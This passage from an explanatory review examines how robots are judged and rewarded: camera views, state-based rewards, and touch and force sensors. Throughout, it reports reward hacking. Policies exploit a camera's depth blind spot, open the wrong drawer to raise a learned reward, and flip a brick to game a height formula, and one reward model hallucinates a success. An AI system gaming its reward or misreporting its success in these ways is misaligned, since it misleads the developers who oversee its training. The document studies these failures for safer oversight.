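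The gains for Robo-Dopamine may be somewhat inflated. The model takes three images as input, so in the single-camera test it received the same image three times. This may have lowered the score that Liang and colleagues used for comparison.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found a similar benefit in *Robo-Dopamine*. They tested their reward model on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. A third of the attempts succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. The model classified 83.9% of them correctly from a single view and 92.8% from several, a difference of 16 attempts. They attribute the difference to occlusion, such as a hand covering a block during stacking. When the block is hidden from one camera, another can still show whether it is in place.

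Tan and colleagues also tested whether the model's scores put frames in the right order. The average correlation was between 0.89 and 0.92 with one view and between 0.94 and 0.96 with several. This is weaker evidence, because Liang and colleagues found that a control that tracks only elapsed time gets a perfect score on this kind of measure. Tan and colleagues then trained robots with the model's rewards, and the robots achieved an average success rate of 95.2% on eight real tasks. But that experiment did not compare rewards from one camera with rewards from several, so it cannot show how much the extra views contributed.

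The benefit of a second camera also depends on how the system combines the views. The simplest method is to score each video separately and average the results. Suppose one video clearly shows a cup in place and scores 1.0, while the robot's arm blocks the view in the other, which scores 0.4. The average of 0.7 is less accurate than the clear video's score alone.

*AnyviewMeter* reports that averaging scores across cameras gave a lower correlation than using the best single camera, in a test of the standard version of Robometer on a simulated cube-picking task. The correlation was 0.788 with the best camera, 0.434 with the average of the best and worst cameras, and 0.501 with the average of all five.

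The paper's alternative is to adapt Robometer to process both views together, with information about where each camera is. For each small patch of an image, the system calculates the line in space along which the camera views that patch. If the camera is at position c and the line has direction d, the six numbers

(d, m), where m = c × d,

identify the line. Two patches from different cameras can show the same point only if their lines meet. For lines (d₁, m₁) and (d₂, m₂), the quantity d₁·m₂ + m₁·d₂ is zero when the lines meet or are parallel, so any other value rules out a shared point. The model receives these numbers along with the images. Its attention mechanism, which determines what information each part of the network can draw on, also lets frames taken at the same moment inform each other.

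From one angle, a cube resting on another can look much like a cube standing behind it. A reward model can use a second angle to distinguish the two arrangements, but only if it relates the two images before reaching a verdict.

The experiments measured the average error in estimated progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Across four simulated tasks, processing the camera views jointly reduced the error by 41% to 69% compared with averaging the scores of a model fine-tuned on single views. In one cube-picking test with unusual camera angles, the error fell from 0.101 to 0.034. On three real tasks with cups, filmed by a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the average error fell about 21%, from 0.103 to 0.081.

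Most of the improvement in the cube-picking test came from processing the camera views jointly. A joint model without the camera geometry reduced the error to 0.037. Geometry made more difference with a single camera, where it reduced the error by 14% to 27%.

The real-robot results are limited evidence about oversight. The recordings were demonstrations with no failures, and they were labeled as if progress increased steadily with time. The researchers tested setbacks by reversing, freezing or partly rewinding the videos, which is easier than arranging a real failure but may look quite different. They did not train a policy with the resulting scores. The method also needs accurate measurements of each camera's position, and the researchers have not yet tested how errors in those measurements affect it.

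No single way of combining views was best in every test of general-purpose models. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of frames, giving it three synchronised views at once raised its Macro-F1 from 0.635 to 0.727. That was 0.048 higher than a majority vote among its verdicts on the separate views. When it scored whole sequences, the majority vote did better, as it did for the three other general-purpose models in the comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol also gained on attempts where each view was sufficient on its own, so an extra camera can make evidence easier to interpret even when the first already shows enough.

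Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views as tiles in a single image, did not gain from extra cameras overall, possibly because tiling leaves less detail in each view. Its score fell where the main view was sufficient and rose on the few videos where it was not. Robo-ValueRL always uses several cameras, yet its Macro-F1 of 0.416 was lower than that of a rule that always reports progress.

Even the order of the cameras can affect the result. Liang and colleagues took 18 clips and changed which camera filled the main input. For all seven evaluators tested, this changed the predicted direction more often than rerunning the same input did, lowering agreement by 10 to 49 percentage points. The images contained the same evidence in either order, so these differences came from how the evaluators processed it. A developer who adds a camera to capture missing evidence still has to check how the reward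 model uses the new view.

### Views for acting and views for judging

The case for wrist cameras rests largely on how they help policies learn, rather than on how well a reward model can judge from their footage. *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim et al., 2022) compared policies that used a wrist camera with policies that used a fixed one. In simulation, the robot had to grasp a cube after changes to the table's height, its texture or the other objects on it. With imitation learning, the average success rate was 92.2% with the wrist camera and 64.4% with the fixed camera. With reinforcement learning, it was 94.7% and 46.6%.

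The pattern was similar on a real robot that had to pick up a sponge. Both policies succeeded 85% of the time in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar ones, the wrist-camera policy succeeded 52% of the time and the fixed-camera policy 20%.

A wrist camera can help a policy generalize because it shows less of the scene. If the gripper and the table both move up by ten centimetres, the wrist camera's view barely changes, so a policy that worked at the old height can work at the new one. A fixed camera shows the whole scene, so the policy can come to rely on more details that happen to stay the same throughout training.

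The advantage disappeared when the wrist camera did not show something the policy needed. In two simulated tasks, the target was out of view to the left or right of the gripper, and policies with only a wrist camera did worse than those with only a fixed one. Using both cameras solved this problem but could make policies less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Hsu and colleagues therefore limited how much information the policy could take from the fixed camera. Across six tasks, this raised the average success rate in unfamiliar conditions from 67.4% to 84.4%.

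Later work has found similar trade-offs. In *MV-UMI* (2025), a robot with only a wrist camera usually picked up a bottle but often failed to place it in a rack, because it could not tell which side had the empty slot. In *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026), the walls of two bins hid a toy from both wrist cameras, but a head camera showed which bin held the toy. A wider view can also lack detail. With only an external camera, the robot in *Eye, Robot* (2025) often touched an eraser but never grasped it.

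A second camera matters most when something blocks the first one's view. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles to simulated scenes that partly hid an object or its destination from the fixed camera. Without a wrist camera, policies' success rates were 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points lower in the original scenes and 22.1 to 45.5 points lower in the obstructed ones.

These studies measure how well robots act, and their results do not carry over directly to how well a reward model judges those actions. In the drawer video, the wrist camera may have been well placed for reaching the handle, but it missed the one event that decided whether the attempt succeeded.

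A policy can also move a wrist camera to get the information it needs. In one of Hsu and colleagues' tasks, a policy with only a wrist camera eventually had some success by "zooming out" to bring more of the scene into view. A judge watching the recording sees only what the policy pointed the camera at, and ordinary training doesn't reward the policy for views that help the judge.

Fixed cameras are not always better for judging whether a robot has succeeded. Tan and colleagues point out that some fine details of a task are visible only from the wrist, and in the benchmark a wrist camera often shows enough. The choice depends on what counts as success in the task. A developer can also train a policy with one set of cameras and judge it with another.

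### Training against a fixed camera

The tests so far used recorded attempts. A policy can adapt to the camera during training, so a blind spot that rarely matters in recordings may then matter much more.

In a 2025 student project at Stanford University, a simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a red target, and Gemma-3, a general-purpose model from Google, supplied the reward from images. Before any training, the students checked how well the reward tracked the actual distance between gripper and target. The correlation was 0.6 when the two were side by side in the image, but −0.2 when one was behind the other along the camera's line of sight, so the reward gave no useful guidance about depth.

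The geometry explains why. Let e be the offset from the target to the gripper, and let u be a direction of length one along the camera's line of sight. Ignoring small changes in apparent size, the image shows only the part of the offset that lies across the line of sight:

e − (e·u)u.

This is zero whenever the gripper is anywhere on the line from the camera through the target, however far from the target it is.

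The trained policy exploited this gap. Across 100 random targets, the gripper ended in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight more than 80% of the time, but it came close enough to the target to count as a success in only 7% of attempts. The 2017 robot hand failed in nearly the same way, though it was judged by humans rather than a model.

The students then trained a new policy with a front camera view in half of the simulated environments and a side view in the other half. The corridor disappeared and the success rate rose to 41%. Each judgment still used only one image, but a position that looked right from the front could now look wrong from the side, because only the target is on both lines of sight. As with the drawer camera, this works only if the policy cannot predict which view will be used to judge it.

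The students called the fix specific to this environment and expected it to fail in many others. Changing the angle helps when a different angle would show the error, but it would not reveal a cup that broke inside a closed drawer. Even with two angles, most attempts failed, although 95% ended fairly close to the target. The project shows that a policy can learn to exploit a fixed camera, but it covered one simple task and only a few training runs, so it gives no estimate of how common this is.

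*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another drawback of varying the angle. The team filmed simulated robots from four sides and used a pretrained model to score how well each video matched a description such as "running". The same behaviour could score differently from different angles, and front views often scored higher because they showed the movement more clearly. Choosing angles at random spreads this bias across the examples, but leaves fewer examples from whichever angle is most informative.

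One method compares videos from different angles and uses the results to train a second model, which scores the robot's physical state instead of its image. This model gives the same state the same score wherever the camera is. It still learns from judgments of video, so it can learn an error that appears from every angle. The method also needs the robot's state at every step, which a simulator can supply directly but a physical robot has to measure.

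## Is it safer to reward measured state than camera images?

Rewarding measured state was safer than rewarding camera images in the most direct comparison available. Luo and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer, using either a reward model that judged camera images or a reward based on the drawer's measured position. Both rewards made the robot more successful, but only the image-based one clearly made it open the wrong drawer more often. However, a state-based reward covers only the quantities someone chose to measure, and outside a simulator those can be expensive or impossible to obtain.

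### Where measured state comes from

In a simulator, state is almost free. The physics engine has to track every object anyway, so a few lines of code can turn its variables into a reward. For the drawer, Luo and colleagues used

completion = d / 54 mm, limited to the range 0 to 1,

where d is how far the middle drawer is open at the end of the attempt.

In a real kitchen, someone has to install equipment to measure d. A motion-capture system tracks reflective markers on objects with several calibrated cameras. A printed marker needs only one ordinary camera, because software can calculate the marker's position from how its pattern appears in the image. A sensor fitted to a hinge or a drawer runner measures a single quantity directly. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which two real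 robots took about two hours to learn to pull a door open. The reward depended on the distance from the robot's hook to the door handle and on how far the door was from the desired angle.

State measurements are observations too, and they can be wrong. An arm can hide a marker from the motion-capture cameras, and a hinge sensor that has slipped may give the wrong angle without any sign of a fault. A simulator can provide the exact state, but on a physical robot a state-based reward uses a few quantities chosen for the task, measured only as well as the equipment allows.

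### Why developers turned to images

The main problem with fitted sensors is that each new task needs new ones. A sensor on a drawer can't help judge whether a towel is folded. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that rewards with direct access to state suit simulators and specially instrumented settings. In open-ended real scenes, the relevant quantities are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

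Writing the reward formula also takes work. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), robot learning has typically depended either on people labelling attempts by hand or on complex, brittle formulas that engineers tune by trial and error. A model that judges video from a written instruction could replace both.

Lee and colleagues trained such a model, RoboReward 8B, and compared it with human judgment as a source of reward for a real robot arm. After training the policy with each reward, they tested it 20 times on each of two tasks.

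| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward came fairly close to the human reward on the drawer task and less close on the monkey task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about robots, did much worse. It gave the full score of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed closed, and a 2 to one in which the robot opened it. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. The video did not clearly show either, so the model had apparently filled in what usually happens.

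RoboReward makes serious errors too. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the reward model of that name, counted the successes each model reported while a robot learned to handle a particular bowl in a cluttered scene. Of RoboReward's 51 reported successes, 45 were false, often because the robot had handled the wrong object. All 18 of Robometer's were real. But Robometer turned out to make the same kind of mistake with drawers, although these results would have made it a reasonable choice for a developer.

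### One drawer task, two kinds of reward

In Luo and colleagues' simulated task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The study classified attempts using the simulator's variables rather than the reward model's output.

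Luo and colleagues trained five policies with Robometer and five with measured completion. Every policy started from the same network, which had learned from demonstrations, trained for 5,040 attempts, and was tested on the same 512 starting conditions. Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Measured completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, and the rise in failures was within the margin of error.

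They then ran policies from both groups on a physical arm, without further training, using a cabinet built to match the simulated one. The table gives the resulting rates, including those for two other rewards they tested.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
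| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Measured completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Each figure for the real arm comes from 120 trials. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with measured completion. The 95% interval was about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The physical cabinet needed no sensors during training because the policies learned from state in the simulator.

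The comparison favours measured state in one respect, because completion uses the same measurement that defines success in the test, and the simulator reports it without error. The rise in the success rate under this reward is therefore unsurprising. The wrong-drawer result is more informative because the completion formula does not include the upper drawer. Opening that drawer added nothing to the reward, so training gave the robot no reason to do it more often.

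### The accuracy figures that hid the problem

Before training, Robometer had seemed good at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Its AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 0.539, barely better than guessing. Most failures were of other kinds, such as never moving a drawer, and Robometer recognised those easily. The overall figure is a weighted average:

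AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here 72 of the 424 failures did, so λ is 0.17 and the calculation is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. The rarer a failure is before training, the less a model's inability to recognise it lowers the overall figure.

A developer watching the success rate during training would also have seen it rise. In a second study, with a different initial policy, Luo and colleagues compared each test attempt before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, among the attempts that had first failed in some way other than choosing the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

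In the main study, Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 after training with Robometer and by 0.062 after training with measured completion. A developer who used Robometer to choose between the two groups of policies would probably have picked the group that opened the wrong drawer more often.

### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of training. Suppose the system seeks a high reward but pays a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then produces each attempt τ with a probability proportional to

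π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ) / β),

where r(τ) is the reward for that attempt. If β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome that made up a share p of the initial attempts will then make up approximately

p × (1 + (average reward for that outcome − average reward for all attempts) / β).

So a type of failure becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if successes score higher. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. If β = 2, the formula predicts that wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14% to about 16% and successes from 17% to about 20%, while other failures would become less common.

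Stronger training can make results worse, because its outcome depends on which attempts score highest. In a simpler version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that the policy uses to generate its movements. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

Applying the rule requires only attempts by the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube came from one of the two positions. They predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks when the decoy was in that position. With a near-red decoy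 there, the rate rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, it fell from 18% to zero.

The rule's predictions held in all nine studies where it was applied, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. The studies cover two simulated tasks and the physical trials cover only the drawer, so it is not yet clear how well the rule works elsewhere. Someone also has to name the suspected failure and label 120 to 512 attempts for it, which is few enough for a person to do from video if no simulator is available.

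### A repair that needs the whole scene

Luo and colleagues scored the same images under different instructions and confirmed that the error came from how Robometer processed the instruction. Under "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero. But under an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one (0.747 against 0.602). Robometer's scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction specified.

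The altered images described earlier remove the evidence Robometer misreads. To make them, the system returns to the simulator's state at each of the eight moments Robometer will judge, resets the unnamed objects and redraws the image. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show all the drawers in their starting positions, so there is no progress to reward.

On these images, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27, so the rule predicted that they would not increase. The prediction held when the policy was trained, both in simulation and on the real arm. In the stacking task, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Redrawing the images without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

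This repair needs no human labels, but it needs a lot of state: the positions of the robot and every object at all eight moments, each object's starting position, and which objects the instruction names. It also needs software that can render a convincing image of a scene that never occurred. Measured completion needs only one number, how far the middle drawer is open. For a task this simple, anyone who can carry out the repair can also compute the state-based reward directly. The repair is more useful in a simulator with many tasks, where writing a separate formula for each would take too long.

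It may also hide damage. If the robot knocked over a glass while opening the drawer, the altered images would show the glass standing, because the instruction did not mention it. Luo and colleagues tried a stricter rule, which cancelled the reward if any object the instruction did not mention moved by more than 1 mm. But in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training with this rule reduced the successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

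A reward based on images can also avoid the problem without redrawing anything. For the second study, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise success at this one task, using 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. Labelling those attempts required measured state, but the classifier judged new ones without it, using features from the policy's two cameras. Training with the classifier raised success by 15.8 points and did not increase wrong-drawer failures.

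### When the measured quantity is the wrong one

Accurate measurements do not guarantee a good reward. In a well-known case from Popov and colleagues' work, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another, and its reward depended on the height of the first brick's underside. Lifting the brick raises its underside, but so does turning it upside down, and the robot learned to flip the brick instead of stacking it.

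The simulator supplied the exact position and orientation of both bricks, but the reward formula used a height and ignored the orientation. The evidence was complete but again misinterpreted, this time by a formula instead of a reward model. A person watching a video would have noticed the upside-down brick immediately.

The drawer experiments contain a milder example. Rewarding measured completion did not clearly increase wrong-drawer failures, but that category leaves out attempts in which the robot also opened the correct drawer. Across all attempts, the share in which the robot opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 5.0 percentage points, just outside the margin of error. The reward measured only the middle drawer, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged opening the upper one.

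Wan and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the tests simulators use to decide whether a robot has reached its goal. These tests usually examine only the final state, so a robot can pass one exactly and still fail the task as a person would understand it. If a cup falls on the floor before the robot puts it in the drawer, the robot still passes a test of whether the cup is in the drawer. They also report that in all the benchmarks that check safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

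### Faults that are hard to put into a formula

People often care about how a robot does a task as well as whether it finishes. In principle, a model that judges video could account for spills, collisions and careless handling without a sensor for each. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models against human judgments from RoboArena, a project in which people compare policies on real robots. They measured how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator did. Guessing would score 0.5.

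Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, and in the low to mid 0.6s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 for tasks that required a tool, such as a whiteboard marker.

The models missed mistakes that were visible in two videos. In one, which Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In the other, some nuts landed outside the plate as a robot poured them from a cup, but two of the models kept raising their scores. Tian and colleagues attribute such scoring errors to training data that consist mostly of successful attempts. When they gave one model descriptions and videos of real failures along with its instructions, it agreed with people more often and made fewer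 serious errors.

Measured state would help with only some of these faults. A simulator can report contact between a lid and a bowl, but detecting it on a real table would require a sensor on one of them or a reliable way to track both. To measure the spill, the system would have to locate every nut. For faults like this, collecting examples of bad behaviour may be more practical than adding instruments.

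### Predicting state-based rewards from images

Another approach is to compute rewards from state in a simulator and train a model to predict them from images. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 simulated tasks, such as opening doors and pressing buttons. Its model receives two images, one from a camera on the gripper, and a sentence describing the goal. The model learned from pairs of moments, much as the 2017 reward model learned from pairs of clips, except that the simulator's formula determined which was better.

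When the true rewards of two moments differed by 6% to 70% of the full range, the model ranked them correctly more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell for larger differences because two states can look alike but have very different rewards. For example, the model could not identify the exact frame in which an object slipped from the gripper.

Krack and colleagues also tested the model on closing a drawer, after training it on opening one. Its accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.93 on the familiar task. Part of the drop came from the new task's reward formula, which gives almost no reward until the drawer is closed and so makes many moments hard to rank. The model did considerably better on attempts by a skilled policy. Their tests on a real robot had no true reward to compare with the model's scores, so they show only that the scores looked plausible.

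The team then used the model to train policies in simulation, but did not let it decide what counted as success. The simulator supplied a reward for completing the task, and the model added a bonus at each step:

bonus = γ × φ(next moment) − φ(current moment),

where φ is the model's score and γ, slightly less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. Over an attempt, each φ cancels against the one in the next bonus, leaving only terms for the first and last moments. If the designer sets the last score to zero, the robot cannot collect extra reward by repeatedly making progress and undoing it. A good φ speeds up learning, while the measured success still determines which policy is best.

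On most of the eight tasks, the robot needed either the simulator's detailed reward or the model's bonus to learn, because the success signal alone was too rare. All three versions failed on one task. Krack and colleagues caution that the theory behind the bonus assumes that φ depends on the full state, while their model receives only images. The two cameras usually showed everything relevant in these scenes, but they might not in a kitchen.

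### What a cheap verdict is worth

In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues compare the availability and credibility of different ways to judge robots. A verdict is highly available if it takes few resources to produce, arrives early and can be repeated often. It is highly credible if a high score is good evidence that the robot did the task. They find that more available verdicts tend to be less credible.

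People can judge most directly whether a robot achieved the task's purpose, but their time is expensive. A formula takes almost no computation once the state is available, but its result is credible only if the measurements and the formula represent the task. A learned reward model can score almost any video with little effort, and the credibility of its scores depends on how well its training generalizes. The signals that take the least effort to obtain come from the policy itself, such as its confidence in its next action, but they may show only that a failure resembles the policy's training data.

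How far a developer needs to trust a score depends on how they use it. Occasional errors may average out when they are choosing among existing recordings, but not when a policy can learn to exploit them. Almost all published accuracy figures for reward models were measured on recordings made without any policy optimising against the model being tested, and Wan and colleagues warn that such figures overstate a model's value for training.

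They propose scoring the policy before and after training with judges that played no part in the training, and comparing the two gains:

share of the gain confirmed = gain according to the independent judges / gain according to the training reward.

A result near 1 suggests real improvement, while a result near 0 suggests that the policy has learned only to score well with one judge. However, the independent judges must make different mistakes. Before training, RoboReward 8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score of 0.95, so it would have been little help in catching Robometer's error. Measured state would have caught it. A developer who cannot instrument every training attempt could still fit sensors to a single test cabinet.

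## What do touch, force and internal signals reveal that cameras miss?

Touch, force and sound sensors can detect how hard a robot presses, whether an object is slipping and whether a part is fully in place. Cameras often miss this information because it depends on what happens between surfaces in contact. A policy's internal activity can also give early warning of failure, although it adds no new measurement of the world.

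In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested how well automated judges can assess robot attempts from images alone. They showed 2,197 recordings from 14 sources to 13 models and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model averaged 0.77. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. The models tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous.

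These results combine cases where the cameras didn't capture the evidence with cases where a model overlooked it. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised the best model's score by 2.4 percentage points, so the model had overlooked some evidence in the full images. The test also left out the newer general-purpose models that Liang and colleagues used. One of the 14 sources, *REASSEMBLE* (2025), recorded force and sound alongside video, so researchers could use it to test how much those signals would help.

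### Failures with little visible trace

| Failure | What a camera may show | Signals that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing too hard | A normal grip, until something bends or breaks | Fingertip pressure, force at the wrist |
| Slip | An object still between the fingers | Sideways movement across a touch sensor, vibration |
| A part not fully seated | A plug, card or nut that looks in place | Force and movement over time |
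| Contact outside the picture | Nothing | Touch-sensitive skin, joint torque, a contact microphone |

In *Seeing Touch from Motion* (2026), a robot with only cameras could not sense how hard it was pressing as it wiped a whiteboard, and it left some of the writing behind. In *eFlesh* (2025), robots with only cameras could not tell whether they had pushed a card all the way into a reader. In a nut-tightening task in *TACTIC* (2026), nothing clearly visible changes when the nut is tight, so the robot has to feel for the change in slip and sideways force.

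A single force reading may not be enough to show that a part is seated. A plug meets resistance both when it slides into place and when it hits the panel around the socket (*CoTacWAM*, 2026). CoTacWAM's failure detector therefore combines recent touch readings with the movements of the joints and gripper. It reports a failure only if its score stays above a threshold for some time, so a brief bump does not trigger an alarm. In *TA-VLA* (2025), a robot arm used the torque in its joints to detect that it had failed to insert a car charger, and it succeeded on the second try.

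### How the sensors work and what they cost

In a camera-based touch sensor, a small camera behind a soft fingertip pad records how the pad deforms when an object presses on it. Software can then estimate the shape of the contact, the pressure and any sideways pull. The parts can be fairly cheap, but the pad wears out and its replacement may give different readings. *TACTIC* used demonstrations collected with four pairs of fingertip cartridges so that the policy would not depend on the quirks of one pair. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) reports that the resting readings of its low-cost touch pads varied after replacement. A judge calibrated on an old pad could misread a new one.

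A wrist force-torque sensor sits between the arm and the gripper. Its metal body flexes slightly under load, and gauges convert the flexing into three forces and three torques. Suppose a single contact at position r applies a force F. The torque at the sensor is

τ = r × F.

Moving the contact point along the direction of F leaves τ unchanged, so the reading alone can identify only a line through the contact point. *Audio-Based Tactile Human-Robot Interaction Recognition* (Yepes and Charbonneau, 2025) describes such sensors as effective but costly. They have no soft surface to wear out, but a hard collision can damage them. The software must subtract the gripper's weight, whose effect on the reading changes as the wrist turns.

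Proximity-sensing skin consists of many small sensors, spread over the robot's body, that detect objects before contact. *Egocentric Tactile and Proximity Sensors as Observation Priors for Humanoid Collision Avoidance* (Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) compares the main types. Capacitive sensors detect objects in any direction through changes in an electric field, but only within about 20 cm. Time-of-flight sensors time reflected light and can detect objects metres away, but only within a narrow field of view. The cost of parts and wiring grows with the area covered. The system also needs each sensor's position and has to filter out readings from the robot's own limbs. Nearby electric fields can disturb capacitive sensors, and background noise can disturb skins that use sound.

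A contact microphone picks up vibrations travelling through the solid part it is attached to and responds much less to sound in the air. It can register a knock some distance away but may miss a steady, silent push. It also picks up the robot's own vibrations. In *Audio-Visual Contact Classification for Tree Structures in Agriculture* (2025), a farm robot's motors and diesel generator added noise that was absent from recordings made with a hand-held probe.

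Microphones can be cheap, and *MicCheck* (2025) used an ordinary clip-on one to sense contact. But a microphone's position and settings matter. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026), a robot had to listen for coffee to finish brewing before it poured. Its success rate rose from 18% to 51% after the team moved the microphone closer to the pot and adjusted its sensitivity.

A camera can sometimes replace a touch sensor. The robot in *VISTA* (2026) estimates contact from images and uses a flexible gripper that cost $77 and survived more than 1,000 trials. It outperformed a version with touch hardware, which often stuttered, scraped and triggered protective stops.

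### Gains in the robot's performance

Most studies of these sensors measure whether they help the robot succeed more often. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model as the controller of a simulated robot in 19 tasks from two benchmarks, UniVTAC and OpenViTac. It compared the same scenes with and without images from touch sensors on the robot's two fingers. *ContactDP* (2026) tested the insertion of electrical connectors, *LuxTac* (2026) tested peg insertion and cube sorting, and *MicCheck* tested picking up and pouring.

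| Task | Success with cameras | Success with the added sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Eight UniVTAC tasks | 76.3% | 93.8% with touch |
| Eleven OpenViTac tasks | 80.6% | 81.8% with touch |
| Inserting three kinds of connector | 40.0–70.4% | 87.4–93.2% with force, 95.8–100% with force and touch |
| Putting a peg in a hole | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 with touch |
| Sorting smooth cubes from dotted ones | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 with touch |
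| Picking up and pouring | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 with sound |

The gains from touch were largest where success depended on fine adjustments during contact. In the cube-sorting task, the dots may have been too small for the touch sensor, whose sensing points were more than 4 mm apart. Of the 19 tasks that Yang and colleagues tested, touch improved results on six, made no difference on nine and worsened results on four. Most of these figures come from ten attempts per task, so a difference of ten percentage points represents a single attempt.

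A sensor's value also depends on what the robot can already see. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) reports that retraining its assembly policies without force readings lowered success by at most 1 percentage point for gears, 5 to 8 points for nuts and 12 to 18 points for pegs, which had the tightest fit. In an earlier study, success with nuts fell from 69% to 40% without force readings. The policy in the 2026 paper could also see, and without force readings it still succeeded with nuts more than 90% of the time.

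*Text2Touch* and the humanoid study by Kohlbrenner and colleagues both involve touch, but neither compares a robot with and without it. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models write reward formulas for a four-fingered hand that rotates an object while holding it in the air. These rewards were state-based, using variables from a simulator. The team then trained a second policy to imitate the behaviour these rewards produced, using only touch and joint readings, and ran that policy on a real hand.

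In simulation, the best machine-written reward formula produced 5.48 full turns per attempt, compared with 4.92 for one that engineers had tuned. It used 7 variables instead of 66, but its attempts were shorter, averaging 24.1 seconds instead of 27.2. On the real hand, Field and colleagues report faster and more stable rotation. Both versions had the same touch sensors, so the improvement came from the reward formula. The sensors guided the real hand but did not supply the reward.

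Kohlbrenner and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to dodge balls using 64 proximity sensors on its upper body. They varied the type of signal and the sensing range, from 0.2 to 2 metres. At the longer ranges, a simple distance reading from non-directional sensors worked about as well as knowing the ball's exact position. Range matters because a ball travelling at 4 to 8 metres per second covers the last 0.2 metres in 25 to 50 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time to move. Sensors that gave a more detailed reading, a grid of 64 distances, did poorly until the team reduced each grid to its smallest value.

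In this experiment, if a contact sensor registered a hit anywhere on the robot's body, the attempt ended and the robot earned no more reward. No camera was needed to detect the hit. But these were ideal sensors without noise, delays or faults. On a real robot, hits on a patch of skin where the sensors had failed would go unpenalized.

### Gains in what a judge can detect

Touch may improve a robot's performance even when a camera can easily show whether the robot succeeded. It can also change how a robot fails without changing how often it succeeds. In *RoboTacDex* (2026), touch did not help a robot hand unscrew more bottles in ten trials, but the typical failure changed from fingers spinning idly around the cap to gripping it more firmly and getting stuck. To find out what a sensor adds to oversight, researchers have to give its readings to the person or system judging the robot.

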